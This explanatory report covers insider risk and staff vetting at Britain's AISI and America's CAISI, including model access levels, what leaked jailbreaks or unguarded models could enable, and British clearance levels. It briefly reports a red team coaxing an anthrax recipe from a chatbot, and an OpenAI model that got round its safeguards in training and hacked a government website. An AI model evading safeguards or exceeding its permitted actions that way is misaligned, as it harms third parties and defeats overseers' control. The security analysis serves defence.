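# Insider Risk and Personnel Vetting at Government AI Testing Institutes

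## What are government AI testing institutes, and what is insider risk?

A government AI testing institute is a public body that evaluates advanced AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Its staff test what dangerous things a model can do and how easily users could bypass its safeguards. They do much of this work before the developer releases the model, so they see systems the public has not and learn where those systems fail. Someone with that knowledge could sell it, take it to a competitor, publish it or accidentally expose it. Governments have long faced the same problem with people who hold military and diplomatic secrets, but the testing institutes are only a few years old and hire many of their specialists from the industry whose products they test.

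Britain and the United States run the two best-known institutes. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar organisations in ten other countries, including France and Japan.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the British body in November 2023 at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It began as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. It is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). On its website, AISI describes its work as testing models before and after release, informing ministers and allied governments, and researching remedies, partly through grants to outside teams.

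A New York Times story of May 2026, carried by The Indian Express, describes four experts in an office on Parliament Square trying to make a chatbot explain how to produce anthrax. It refused at first, but after they used a custom algorithm to bombard it with thousands of automated questions and prompts, it gave them a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The same group, a "red team" that plays the part of attackers, had recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The institute tells developers about the faults it finds, and they try to fix them. It also tests models' skills. In one test, models from Anthropic and OpenAI worked through a 32-step attack on a corporate network in much less time than the roughly 20 hours a skilled human hacker would need. The institute publishes some of its research but keeps much of it private, sharing it only with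 certain government agencies and companies.

DSIT (2026) said in its annual report that AISI had grown to over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. The New York Times gave a total of roughly 100 employees, which is probably too low because the institute also lists policy, operations and strategy teams.

The published budget figures mix annual sums with totals. AISI reports funding of £66 million per financial year. The New York Times' figure of £360 million is more than five times that and makes sense only as a total over several years. Mint's *AI oversight*, a September 2026 opinion piece, mentions a government grant of £240 million in 2025 alongside the same annual £66 million. The October 2026 Budget added £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which does not say what period it covers.

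### The American institute, CAISI

The American body has changed its name twice. It started as the US AI Safety Institute, after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and MeriTalk pointed out that the new name dropped the word "safety". On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", a change explained on the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page. The official name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its current agreements with developers date from its time as CAISI, which is still the more familiar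 name.

According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers and running unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign models for backdoors and other covert behaviour.

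CAISI is much smaller than Britain's AISI. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) puts the figure at about $15 million by adding half of a $10 million government loan spread over two years, which makes AISI's funding almost six times CAISI's. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, uses the $10 million figure and makes the British budget about eight times as large. Transformer also says AISI has more than three times the staff, which suggests a few dozen people at CAISI.

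Neither institute is a regulator. AISI cannot order a company to do anything, and no statute sets out CAISI's duties. A House bill would write CAISI into law with $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, told a hearing in July 2026 that CAISI needed closer to $100 million. Transformer supports the bill because an administration can easily sideline a body with no basis in statute, and events in 2026 support this view. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. By November the centre had no permanent director, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had earlier relayed a report that three senior officials would move there outright.

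The blurred reporting line matters for personnel security because it means more people see test results. People at other agencies already had access. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026), evaluators from across government may take part in CAISI's tests and give feedback through an interagency group, the TRAINS Taskforce. A check on CAISI's own employees therefore covers only some of the people with access.

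### Access by agreement

Developers voluntarily give both institutes access to unreleased models. The American agreements began in August 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum giving the institute access to major new models before and after public release (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. The two older agreements continue under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. According to NIST, developers "frequently" provide versions with reduced safeguards or none.

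Testing is voluntary in the United States, but companies face a good deal of government pressure. An executive order of June 2026 asked companies to submit new models for government review before release. A White House official told reporters that timing and scope were entirely up to the companies, but Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to partners vetted by the government after the administration asked it to. Britain has much less leverage over American firms. AISI has access agreements with the major developers but, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri stress, no legal power to make any of them share a model.

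AISI can lose this access quickly, as it did in September 2026. On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release. Later that month, it emerged that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the British until American agencies had reviewed them. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had told a parliamentary committee in writing that "trusted relationships" enabled the institute to do its testing, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Access returned after 17 days. Asked how long it would last, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any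 outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

The reasons reported at the time did not include doubts about AISI's staff. A senior American official said that these were American companies, that the policy applied to every new frontier model, and that the White House wanted to review the models and make sure US systems were secure before American partners received them. The episode still matters for insider risk, because a leak by an AISI employee would give a developer, or Washington, a far better reason to refuse access. A regulator with a statutory right of inspection could keep inspecting after a leak, but AISI would have to persuade the companies to let it back in.

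### Four kinds of insider

Insider risk is the chance that someone with authorised access causes harm, on purpose or by carelessness. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) say that an organisation trusts people by giving them access to things it values, and they define an insider as a person who betrays that trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. Paul Martin used to head the British government's protective security agency. The paper is mostly about AI systems that might turn against the organisations that deploy them, but it starts from what practitioners know about people. Martin and Mercer argue that insiders are better placed to do damage than outsiders because they already have access, understand the organisation and its security, and may have authority over others.

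Martin and Mercer sort human cases by several variables, including whether the person acts deliberately or unwittingly, whether anyone outside directs them, and whether their inclination to do harm came before or after joining. Motive is not on their list, but adding it sorts the cases that matter to a testing institute into four kinds.

A recruited or planted agent works for an outside party, typically a foreign state. A planted agent takes the job to betray the employer, while a recruited agent joins in good faith and turns later. Martin and Mercer consider insiders directed by a capable hostile state potentially the most harmful. They report that most known insiders became active after joining, and that deliberate infiltration is less common. This finding covers only known cases, and they concede that the best insiders may never be found. A well-prepared plant is presumably among the hardest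 to find.

An employee who takes secrets to a new job is usually not acting on behalf of an outside party. The secret may be a file or just a memory of how a rival's model failed under test, and it can be hard to distinguish from ordinary professional skill. This is a constant concern for the institutes because they intend some staff to stay only a short time, and the companies they test are among the obvious places to go next. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that CAISI should recruit talented people for "tours of duty", and some AISI staff use the same phrase about their own jobs. AISI pays at most £145,000 a year below the senior leadership, and many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to join.

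A discloser acts on conscience, giving information to a journalist, a legislator or the public in the belief that secrecy is doing harm. Under the ban on CAISI's publications, an evaluator there could find something alarming in a model and have no official way to tell the public. The former officials who described the White House reporting line to the Associated Press made a milder disclosure, about management rather than test results, and stayed anonymous to spare current staff any repercussions. Martin and Mercer list leaking alongside fraud, sabotage and espionage. That is reasonable from the employer's side, because a published jailbreak is equally usable whatever the publisher's motive. The public may see it differently when the disclosure is about a danger the government chose to keep quiet, so the discloser is the only kind of insider whose harm is open to real dispute.

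A careless user intends no harm but may send results to the wrong address, keep old access rights after changing roles, or set up a test on a badly isolated network. The broader definition of insider risk is more useful because it covers such mistakes as well as betrayal. Carelessness is especially dangerous at a testing institute because the system being tested can take actions itself. According to The Straits Times, models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing in 2026, and one OpenAI model got round its safeguards in training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website. The developers were running those models themselves, but an institute runs the same sort of system, sometimes with the safeguards removed, and an evaluator's mistake could have the same result.

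### Checks before hiring and monitoring afterwards

Personnel vetting means checking a person's identity, record, finances and connections before and during sensitive work. One possible result is a security clearance, a formal government decision that the person may have access to classified material up to a stated level. Britain and the United States each have several levels. An employee can pass vetting checks without holding a clearance.

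The distinction matters at the testing institutes because much of what their staff handle is not classified. CAISI's remit is unclassified evaluations, although its 2026 agreements also support testing in classified environments. An unreleased model is primarily a company's commercial secret, and rules written for classified documents do not automatically apply to it.

Martin and Mercer divide protective measures into three groups. Pre-trust measures are checks made before the organisation decides to trust someone. It verifies identity documents, looks for a criminal record, confirms education and work history, and may look for serious debts, psychological vulnerabilities or links to hostile groups. In-trust measures apply after it has granted access. They include confidential channels for colleagues to raise concerns, software that flags unusual behaviour on computer systems, tools that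 detect data leaving the network, and continuing support for staff, which practitioners call aftercare. The third group, foundations, includes governance and workplace culture and supports the other two.

Pre-trust measures work best against the planted agent, who already has something to hide when interviewed. They can do little about someone who joins honestly and is recruited later, and even less about carelessness. If most insiders do turn after joining, in-trust measures matter more. Limiting access helps with all four kinds of insider, because people can't leak what they have never seen, but Martin and Mercer warn that employees tend to accumulate access over time and that determined insiders usually find ways around the controls.

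Martin and Mercer call the evidence on the origins of insider risk "flimsy" and note that many established practices have only a limited empirical basis. Practitioners are still looking for reliable early signs. Certain personality traits, including narcissism and psychopathy, are associated with a slightly higher risk of insider behaviour, but the link is too weak to be much use in judging any one applicant.

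The model also has no separate stage for people who have left. An evaluator who resigns loses their pass and laptop but still knows what they learned at work, and the employer's monitoring ends. The institute must then rely on continuing duties of secrecy and on post-employment restrictions, which are legal or contractual limits on what work former employees may take and whom they may contact.

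## What could an insider at a testing institute give away?

What an insider could give away depends on how much access they have to a model, which varies a good deal among evaluators. Someone who can only type questions into an unreleased chatbot learns how it answers, while someone who can also retrain it or read the developer's notes on its safeguards learns much more about why it answers that way and where it is likely to fail.

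### How far evaluators can see into a model

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort outside access into three levels in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code does not say what that means in practice. The levels are an attempt to fill that gap. Each combines what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it and how long they have.

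Access Level 1 (AL1) is black-box access, meaning the evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers but cannot look inside the model. Even at this level, Charnock and colleagues include a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. The evaluator can also switch off the classifiers, which are separate filters that screen prompts and answers, and can read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The developer supplies the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) and describes its safeguards, including how it built the filters. The evaluator gets at least 20 working days.

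Access Level 2 (AL2), or grey-box access, adds fine-tuning, which means further training on data the evaluator chooses. It also adds log-probabilities, which record how probable each piece of the model's output was. Log-probabilities make test results more precise, but researchers can also use them to estimate a model's size and parts of its architecture. An evaluator could therefore work out a secret that the developer never handed over.

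At Access Level 3 (AL3), or white-box access, the evaluator can read and change the values the model computes internally as it processes a prompt, and can inspect the filters directly. The developer also provides its full internal test reports, the thresholds at which the filters act and a detailed breakdown of the training data. Charnock and colleagues do not list the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, among the things a developer would provide. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, uses the same three levels but adds the weights to AL3. This greatly increases the security risk, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. According to Charnock and colleagues, as of January 2026 outside evaluators had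 not yet tried white-box access on any closed model.

The two main institutes appear to work at AL1 with parts of AL2. The AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that good testing required a helpful-only model alongside the version meant for release, the ability to turn safeguards on and off, and fine-tuning through the developer's interface. It isn't clear from the paper that every company agreed to this, but later accounts match parts of the list. By 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic had given both AISI and CAISI several versions of their safety classifiers, along with the classifiers' scores and details of the safeguards' architecture, known vulnerabilities and content policies. Charnock and colleagues treat this as an example of AL2. Developers also send CAISI models with reduced safeguards, which need only AL1.

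Evaluators often have little time with a model. AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, far short of the 20 working days in the European code. Short access limits how much an evaluator can study but does little to protect the model's secrets, since one good jailbreak is enough to do harm.

### What staff may hold

No single employee is likely to have access to everything described below. AISI said in an early account that it divided staff into groups with named lists and gave each group only the access it needed. How long each secret stays valuable is a matter of judgement, and depends mostly on when the model it concerns is released or changed.

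#### Unreleased models and their release dates

Rival developers, investors and journalists would like to know whether a new model exists, how good it is and when it will launch. AISI assigns one code name to each main AI company and another to each pre-deployment exercise, which suggests that it treats even the identity of the company under test as sensitive. The information is valuable until launch day, when it becomes almost worthless. AISI's lighter tests take one to two weeks and its deepest ones several weeks, so that period is usually short, but some models stay unreleased for much longer, including some that CAISI has tested. An insider could send a release date in a text message without copying any files. The damage from such a leak would be mainly commercial.

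#### Versions with the safeguards off

An evaluator normally uses a helpful-only model, one without the usual safeguards, through the developer's servers and does not hold a copy. An insider can therefore give away use of the model, by running requests for someone else or for their own ends, and can save or remember its outputs. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who asks a helpful-only model for help with a cyberattack. Criminals and hostile states would want this access, but they have alternatives such as WormGPT, a tool launched in 2023 and built on an openly available model that its creator claimed to have fine-tuned on malware data. An unguarded frontier model is worth more to them than these alternatives only to the extent that it is more capable, so its value falls as open models catch up.

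#### Jailbreaks that still work

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to ignore its safety training. It does not change the model, and its effect ends with the session, so every attacker has to supply the input again. This makes a jailbreak easy to steal and use elsewhere. Anyone who obtained the method that AISI's red team used on OpenAI's chatbot could skip the hours the team spent finding it.

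A particular prompt loses its value once the developer blocks it, perhaps within days of AISI's report. A general technique stays useful longer because it may work on the next version or on a competitor's model. An insider could memorize a short prompt or the idea behind a technique, but not the code of an automated attack that sends thousands of prompts. However, a skilled evaluator who remembers how the attack worked could probably recreate the code.

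#### Results and methods of dangerous-capability tests

A hostile reader can learn from a test score which model to use for which task. The score is easy to remember, but it goes out of date as soon as better models appear. A transcript is more dangerous. The anthrax recipe that AISI's testers extracted is hazardous in itself, and will remain so even if the developer updates the model. Few people could memorize such a document, but a trained biologist might need to remember only the one step missing from public sources.

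The tests could attract different buyers, including the companies being tested. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well on them without making it any safer. AISI says evaluators need to protect their tests, for example by getting developers to promise not to log what evaluators type. It also designs and approves its evaluations before a model arrives, so the same methods can be used on many models and stay valuable for longer than any one result.

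Government evaluators may also hold sensitive information unrelated to any particular company. According to AISI, assessing how a model could contribute to real harm often requires highly sensitive information about specific paths to harm and the people who might follow them. Some of this presumably comes from intelligence or defence agencies. A foreign intelligence service might want this information more than anything the developers supply, because it would show what the government knows and is worried about.

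#### Developers' confidential documents

The papers that OpenAI and Anthropic shared on their safeguards would interest both attackers and competitors. Attackers would want the known vulnerabilities, which lose value as the companies fix them. Competitors would want the architecture, which probably carries over between versions and so stays valuable for longer.

An evaluator could not memorise a long technical document but could easily remember a good idea from it. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who review several AI companies could inadvertently carry knowledge from one to another. Both AISI and CAISI test models from direct competitors, so even loyal staff pose this risk.

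#### Access credentials

Passwords, security keys and login tokens are useful until someone revokes them, which could take minutes or months. An intelligence service might prefer them to any document, because they let it search the institute's systems itself. A person can memorize a password but usually not a long token, though copying one takes seconds.

Attackers can also gain access without a disloyal employee, often by tricking people into revealing credentials or stealing them from another company's software. In August 2025, Google's threat intelligence group reported that attackers had stolen login tokens belonging to Drift, a chatbot made by Salesloft. They used the tokens to extract large volumes of data from Drift customers' Salesforce accounts, then searched that data for more credentials. A similar theft from an evaluator could give attackers access to a model with its safeguards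 off.

#### Model weights

Model weights would be the most valuable item on the list to a hostile state or a rival developer. The model's own developer could not repair the loss, because it cannot update a stolen copy. The weights would keep much of their value until freely downloadable models became as good. An insider could not memorise them and would have to move a very large file to copy them. Nothing published about AISI or CAISI indicates that their staff hold weights.

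Hurel and colleagues describe a case in which research access led to the loss of a model's weights. In February 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers without adequate controls, and the full model appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Someone can also steal a model without its weights through distillation, which means collecting the model's answers in bulk and training an imitation on them. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this to its models through automated queries. An insider could try the same from an institute's account, but the developer might well notice the volume of queries needed.

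### RUSI's ratings of the risk

Of these sources, Hurel and colleagues make the most systematic attempt to connect access with danger. RUSI consulted 39 people from AI companies, evaluation organisations, government and civil society, through individual consultations and three online workshops held between October and December 2025. Participants and other specialists reviewed drafts in early 2026.

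One classification has seven categories of risk. Three concern the model itself: theft, capability reconstruction (learning enough about how a developer built a model to build a similar one) and manipulation, such as planting a hidden backdoor. The others are jailbreaking, accidental exposure, credential compromise and access persistence, in which an account keeps working after the authorised period ends. The classification treats weaponisation, the use of a model to cause real-world harm, as a possible outcome and rates it separately.

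The ratings in the table are those of Hurel and colleagues. A dash means that they judged the combination not applicable.

| Kind of access | Theft | Recon-struction | Manipu-lation | Jailbreak | Accidental exposure | Credentials | Persistence | Weapon-isation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries (AL1–2) | Medium | Low | – | High | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Reading model internals (AL2–3) | High | Medium | – | Medium | High | Medium | – | Medium |
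| Changing model internals (AL2–3) | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Settings and system prompts (AL1–2) | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | – |
| Training data (AL2–3) | – | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – | Medium |
| Evaluation data and results (AL1–2) | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – | Low |
| Connected tools and systems (AL1–2) | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | High | – |
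| Servers and computing hardware (AL2–3) | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High | Medium |

"High" means the access is a main route to the threat and an attack would be significantly harder without it. "Medium" means the access makes the threat noticeably worse, and "low" means it contributes only a little or indirectly. The ratings do not measure the damage that would follow. Querying a model is a main route to a jailbreak, and reading its internals is a main route to theft, so both are rated "high", although theft would usually do far more damage than a jailbreak.

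Hurel and colleagues conclude that the ability to change a model's internals carries the most risk, and that queries and evaluation data carry the least. Institute staff work mostly with queries and test results. But fine-tuning counts as changing the internals, so an institute that gets the fine-tuning access AISI has asked for moves into the highest-risk category. Evaluation data, though low-risk overall, rates "high" for accidental exposure, the risk that a careless employee creates.

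Their "low" rating for the weaponisation of evaluation data is harder to accept for a government body. They were thinking of threat models that might help an attacker choose targets. A private evaluator may hold little more than that, but an institute working with security agencies may hold recipes, details of failed safeguards and sensitive information about who might use them.

RUSI's study covers evaluation companies and independent researchers who test closed models. It does not cover government testing institutes, and it excludes access by government regulators and law enforcement. Government institutes probably have better protected buildings and networks than a small evaluation company, but they are also more obvious targets for foreign intelligence. It is unclear which difference matters more, so the study's ratings are a rough starting point for AISI or CAISI.

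Google helped fund the project and, as a developer, has its own interest in how much outsiders see. The paper carries a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily Google's. Despite the funding, Hurel and colleagues argue against blanket restrictions and want access to expand under shared rules. The thin evidence is a bigger weakness. They acknowledge that some threats are hypothetical, call the ratings indicative, and draw many examples from incidents that did not involve evaluators.

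The table also omits two things that matter for staff. It has no row for release dates or other commercial timing, and it doesn't distinguish information that someone must copy from information they can remember. The controls that Hurel and colleagues propose, such as credentials that expire automatically, work much better on information that must be copied.

### What insiders have taken from AI companies

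The prosecution of Linwei Ding shows how an engineer took secrets out of a large AI developer. Ding joined Google in 2019 and, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described the chips, networking equipment and software that Google uses to train large AI models.

He was building a second career in China at the time. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports prosecutors' allegations that a young company, Rongshu, offered him a job as chief technology officer, and that he founded his own company, Zhisuan, in 2023. In one document, Zhisuan claimed experience with Google's computing platform and proposed to "replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said he told Google about neither company, and had an intern use his identification card to make him appear to be at the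 office while he was in China. In December 2023, less than two weeks before leaving Google, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

The charges and the result changed several times:

- In March 2024, federal agents arrested Ding on four counts of trade-secret theft, each carrying up to 10 years in prison, as Fortune's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (2024) reported. Prosecutors widened the case in 2025 and added economic espionage.
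- In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of espionage and seven of trade-secret theft after an 11-day trial, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.
- On 20 August 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out part of the conviction (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) carried the news that day). He found too little evidence that Ding had known or intended, while he was taking the files, that this would benefit the Chinese government. The seven theft convictions stood.
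- On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced him to a day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too lenient for a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property".

The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies. One of them, the start-up incubator MiraclePlus, denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

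A testing institute would not normally hold most of what Ding took, since evaluators have little need for the design of a developer's supercomputers. But his method would work almost anywhere. He had legitimate access, copied files for almost a year, and stayed at Google for seven months after the last upload. He had worked there for about three years before he began, which fits Martin and Mercer's finding that most known insiders turn after joining.

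The outcome also matters to an institute that hopes the law will deter its staff. Prosecutors had a record of the uploads, a start-up based on them and evidence that Ding had applied to a Chinese government talent programme, but the espionage counts still failed. He had applied to the programme in late 2023, after he copied the files. An evaluator who leaves with a memorised jailbreak creates no record of uploads, so a prosecutor would have much less evidence.

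Carelessness has exposed developers' information too. Hurel and colleagues cite a Business Insider report that an Anthropic contractor left a folder open to anyone online, with guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning the company's AI. The report found no evidence of malicious use.

### Leaks from the institutes themselves

It is much harder to establish whether anyone at a testing institute has leaked a model, a jailbreak or a test result. None of the incidents that Hurel and colleagues describe involves staff at AISI or CAISI. That is weak reassurance, because they were not studying government bodies and they note that companies and researchers disclose few incidents involving frontier models. The former officials who described CAISI's reporting lines revealed nothing about a model.

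An institute that discovered a leak would have reasons to keep it quiet, since developers might withdraw access. An institute might also never find out that it had a leak. If a jailbreak that AISI had reported in confidence began to circulate online, the source could be an AISI evaluator, an employee of the developer or an outsider who had found the same weakness independently.

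## What checks do the institutes make on their staff?

In Britain and the United States, how thorough the checks are depends on the post. At Britain's AISI, an evaluator who tests an unreleased model for hacking skills may have passed only a basic check of identity, work history and criminal record, while the head of a research team needs a clearance that involves MI5 and a credit agency. Some American posts require a higher clearance. Britain publishes its general rules in detail, and AISI's job adverts show how the institute applies them.

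### The British levels

The Institute for Government's *Government security vetting* explains the three classifications of British government information by the harm a leak could do. Most information is OFFICIAL, and a leak would cause no more than moderate damage. A leak of SECRET information could threaten someone's life or damage Britain's security or foreign relations, and a leak of TOP SECRET information could cause deaths or exceptionally grave damage. Departments decide how much vetting each post needs based on what the post-holder will see, so DSIT sets the levels for AISI.

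Every civil servant, and any contractor or temporary worker with access to government assets, must pass the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS). The employer itself checks the person's identity, right to work in Britain, employment history and unspent convictions, meaning those the law still requires a person to disclose. According to the Cabinet Office's *HMG Personnel Security Controls* (2018), the employment check covers the past three years, including any time abroad that adds up to six months or more. Recruits who have recently arrived from another country may have to supply a police certificate from there. Passing BPSS allows access to OFFICIAL material and, in exceptional cases and with written authorisation, supervised access to SECRET material.

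BPSS does not include checks of MI5's records or the person's finances. AISI's adverts refer to "BPSS clearance", but clearances start at the next level up. The government's guide to them, *National security vetting*, lists what each one adds.

The Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC) is for posts that bring people close to public figures at risk of attack, let them enter sensitive sites unescorted or give them information useful to terrorists. The applicant fills in a security questionnaire. Officials then check spent and unspent convictions, the employer's files and the records of MI5, the domestic security service. They interview the applicant only if concerns remain or MI5 recommends it. The Cabinet Office says the MI5 check may also reveal links to espionage or to the spread of weapons of mass destruction, including links through family and associates. But CTC doesn't include a credit check,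 so serious debts could easily go unnoticed.

The Security Check (SC) adds a review of the applicant's credit and financial history. It allows regular, unsupervised access to SECRET material and occasional, supervised access to TOP SECRET. An applicant with unresolved money problems may have to complete a second, financial questionnaire, and the checks may extend to people they named in the first one.

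Staff without access to SECRET material also need SC if their post would let them do as much damage as someone with that access, or if they would know enough to build up a full picture of a SECRET plan, policy or project. This rule could matter a good deal at AISI, where much of the sensitive material comes from companies. DSIT could use it to require SC for an evaluator who knows how to make a model produce a weapons recipe, whatever the classification of the model or the recipe.

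Developed Vetting (DV) is for people with frequent, unsupervised access to TOP SECRET material, or any access to TOP SECRET "codeword" material, which has extra restrictions. An investigator reviews the applicant's finances in full, including assets and debts shared with a partner, and interviews the applicant and people who know them. The applicant's interview usually lasts about three hours. According to UK Security Vetting's *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, the interview covers family background, past drug use, money, general political views, foreign travel and hobbies, and aims to find anything that could leave the person open to bribery or blackmail. The Institute for Government says DV can take more than six months, while BPSS takes weeks or less.

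Enhanced SC is an intermediate option for a limited set of posts. It gives the same level of access as SC but adds an interview, a full financial review and a questionnaire about the applicant's internet use. Departments can require it for access to particular information systems, or for overseas posts with a significant threat of espionage.

### How officials reach a decision

An employer must sponsor anyone seeking a British clearance, confirm that the post needs one and complete BPSS before the vetting starts. UK Security Vetting (UKSV), part of the Cabinet Office, then does most of the vetting. Either UKSV or the department makes the final decision.

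Officials have no set list of things that lead to failure. They weigh favourable and unfavourable information against the demands of the post, and consider whether the applicant was open about any problem. The factors in the Cabinet Office guidance include poor judgement, extreme beliefs, vulnerability to pressure and potential conflicts of interest. Conflicts of interest are relevant to recruits who still have ties to an AI company, but BPSS contains no equivalent assessment.

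UK Security Vetting says in *Vetting explained* that it may also need to understand an applicant's nationality, time spent abroad and overseas connections, particularly in countries with which Britain has difficult relations. It adds that the government now reserves relatively few posts for British nationals.

Officials can also grant a clearance with conditions. According to the applicants' guide *SC*, they may add restrictions to reduce a risk or a conflict of interest, or schedule an interim review of a particular concern, usually 18 months to two years later. This lets DSIT hire someone with a complicated background while still addressing the concerns it raises.

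People who already work for the organisation, including contractors, can appeal against a refusal internally and then to an independent panel. An applicant without a job offer has no right of appeal and may never learn the reason.

### How much British residence does each level need?

UK AISI and the Cabinet Office agree on the UK residence requirement for DV but not for the lower clearance levels. AISI says on its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, that CTC and SC usually require at least two years of recent UK residence, and DV at least ten. The Cabinet Office gives a range of three to ten years, depending on the level, without a separate figure for each.

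The Cabinet Office figure is the safer one, because that department sets vetting policy for the whole government. Its range implies about three years for CTC, ten for DV and something in between for SC. *Do I need to meet any specific eligibility criteria to apply?* (2020), from the Senedd (the Welsh parliament), is consistent with this range. It asks applicants whether they have lived in the UK for at least three years, because they will undergo national security vetting.

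Three years of UK residence is not a strict minimum. Residence matters because officials need British records to search, but the Cabinet Office says that a shorter period does not necessarily rule an applicant out. The decision-maker has to consider which checks are possible and whether they give enough assurance. AISI's figure of "usually" two years may describe what has been enough in practice. The Cabinet Office guidance also dates from 2018, and practice may have relaxed since.

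A researcher who moves from California to London to join AISI could pass BPSS within weeks, perhaps with an American police certificate, but would probably wait two or three years for CTC because of the requirement.

| Level | What it adds | Access it normally allows | UK residence | Formal review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPSS | Identity, right to work, employment history, unspent convictions | OFFICIAL | No set period | No set interval |
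| CTC | Security questionnaire, employer's files, spent convictions, MI5 records | People, places and information at risk from terrorism | About 3 years (AISI: 2 or more) | 10 years |
| SC | Credit and financial history | SECRET; TOP SECRET occasionally, under supervision | Between 3 and 10 years (AISI: 2 or more) | 10 years |
| DV | Full financial review, interviews with the applicant and referees | TOP SECRET | 10 years | 7 years |

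Contractors face earlier reviews, after five years for CTC and seven for SC, if their firm has no Facility Security Clearance (the government's approval of a company's own security arrangements).

### What AISI asks of its recruits

Not all AISI posts require national security vetting, according to the careers page. In practice this means that some staff need only BPSS.

UK AISI's *Expression of Interest* for its Cyber and Autonomous Systems Team is open to people at every level of seniority. The team studies whether AI models can break into computer networks and carry out long tasks on their own. It also runs pre-deployment tests, and AISI gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as an example of a model the team has tested. The security requirements are modest: recruits must pass a criminal record check and the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) before appointment. AISI has a "strong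 preference" for people eligible for Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC) clearance, and says the advert will state if a post needs more.

These terms are AISI's standard text for technical recruits, though the cyber team's work seems sensitive enough to justify stricter terms. The same security paragraph appears word for word in another of UK AISI's *Expression of Interest* notices, for researchers who would develop ways to control AI agents and investigate their misbehaviour.

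AISI prefers candidates who are eligible for a Counter-Terrorist Check, but they need not have passed one. Eligibility mainly depends on having lived in Britain long enough to be vetted. AISI can also hire people who aren't eligible. Under these terms, an evaluator could test an unreleased model after passing only the Baseline Personnel Security Standard.

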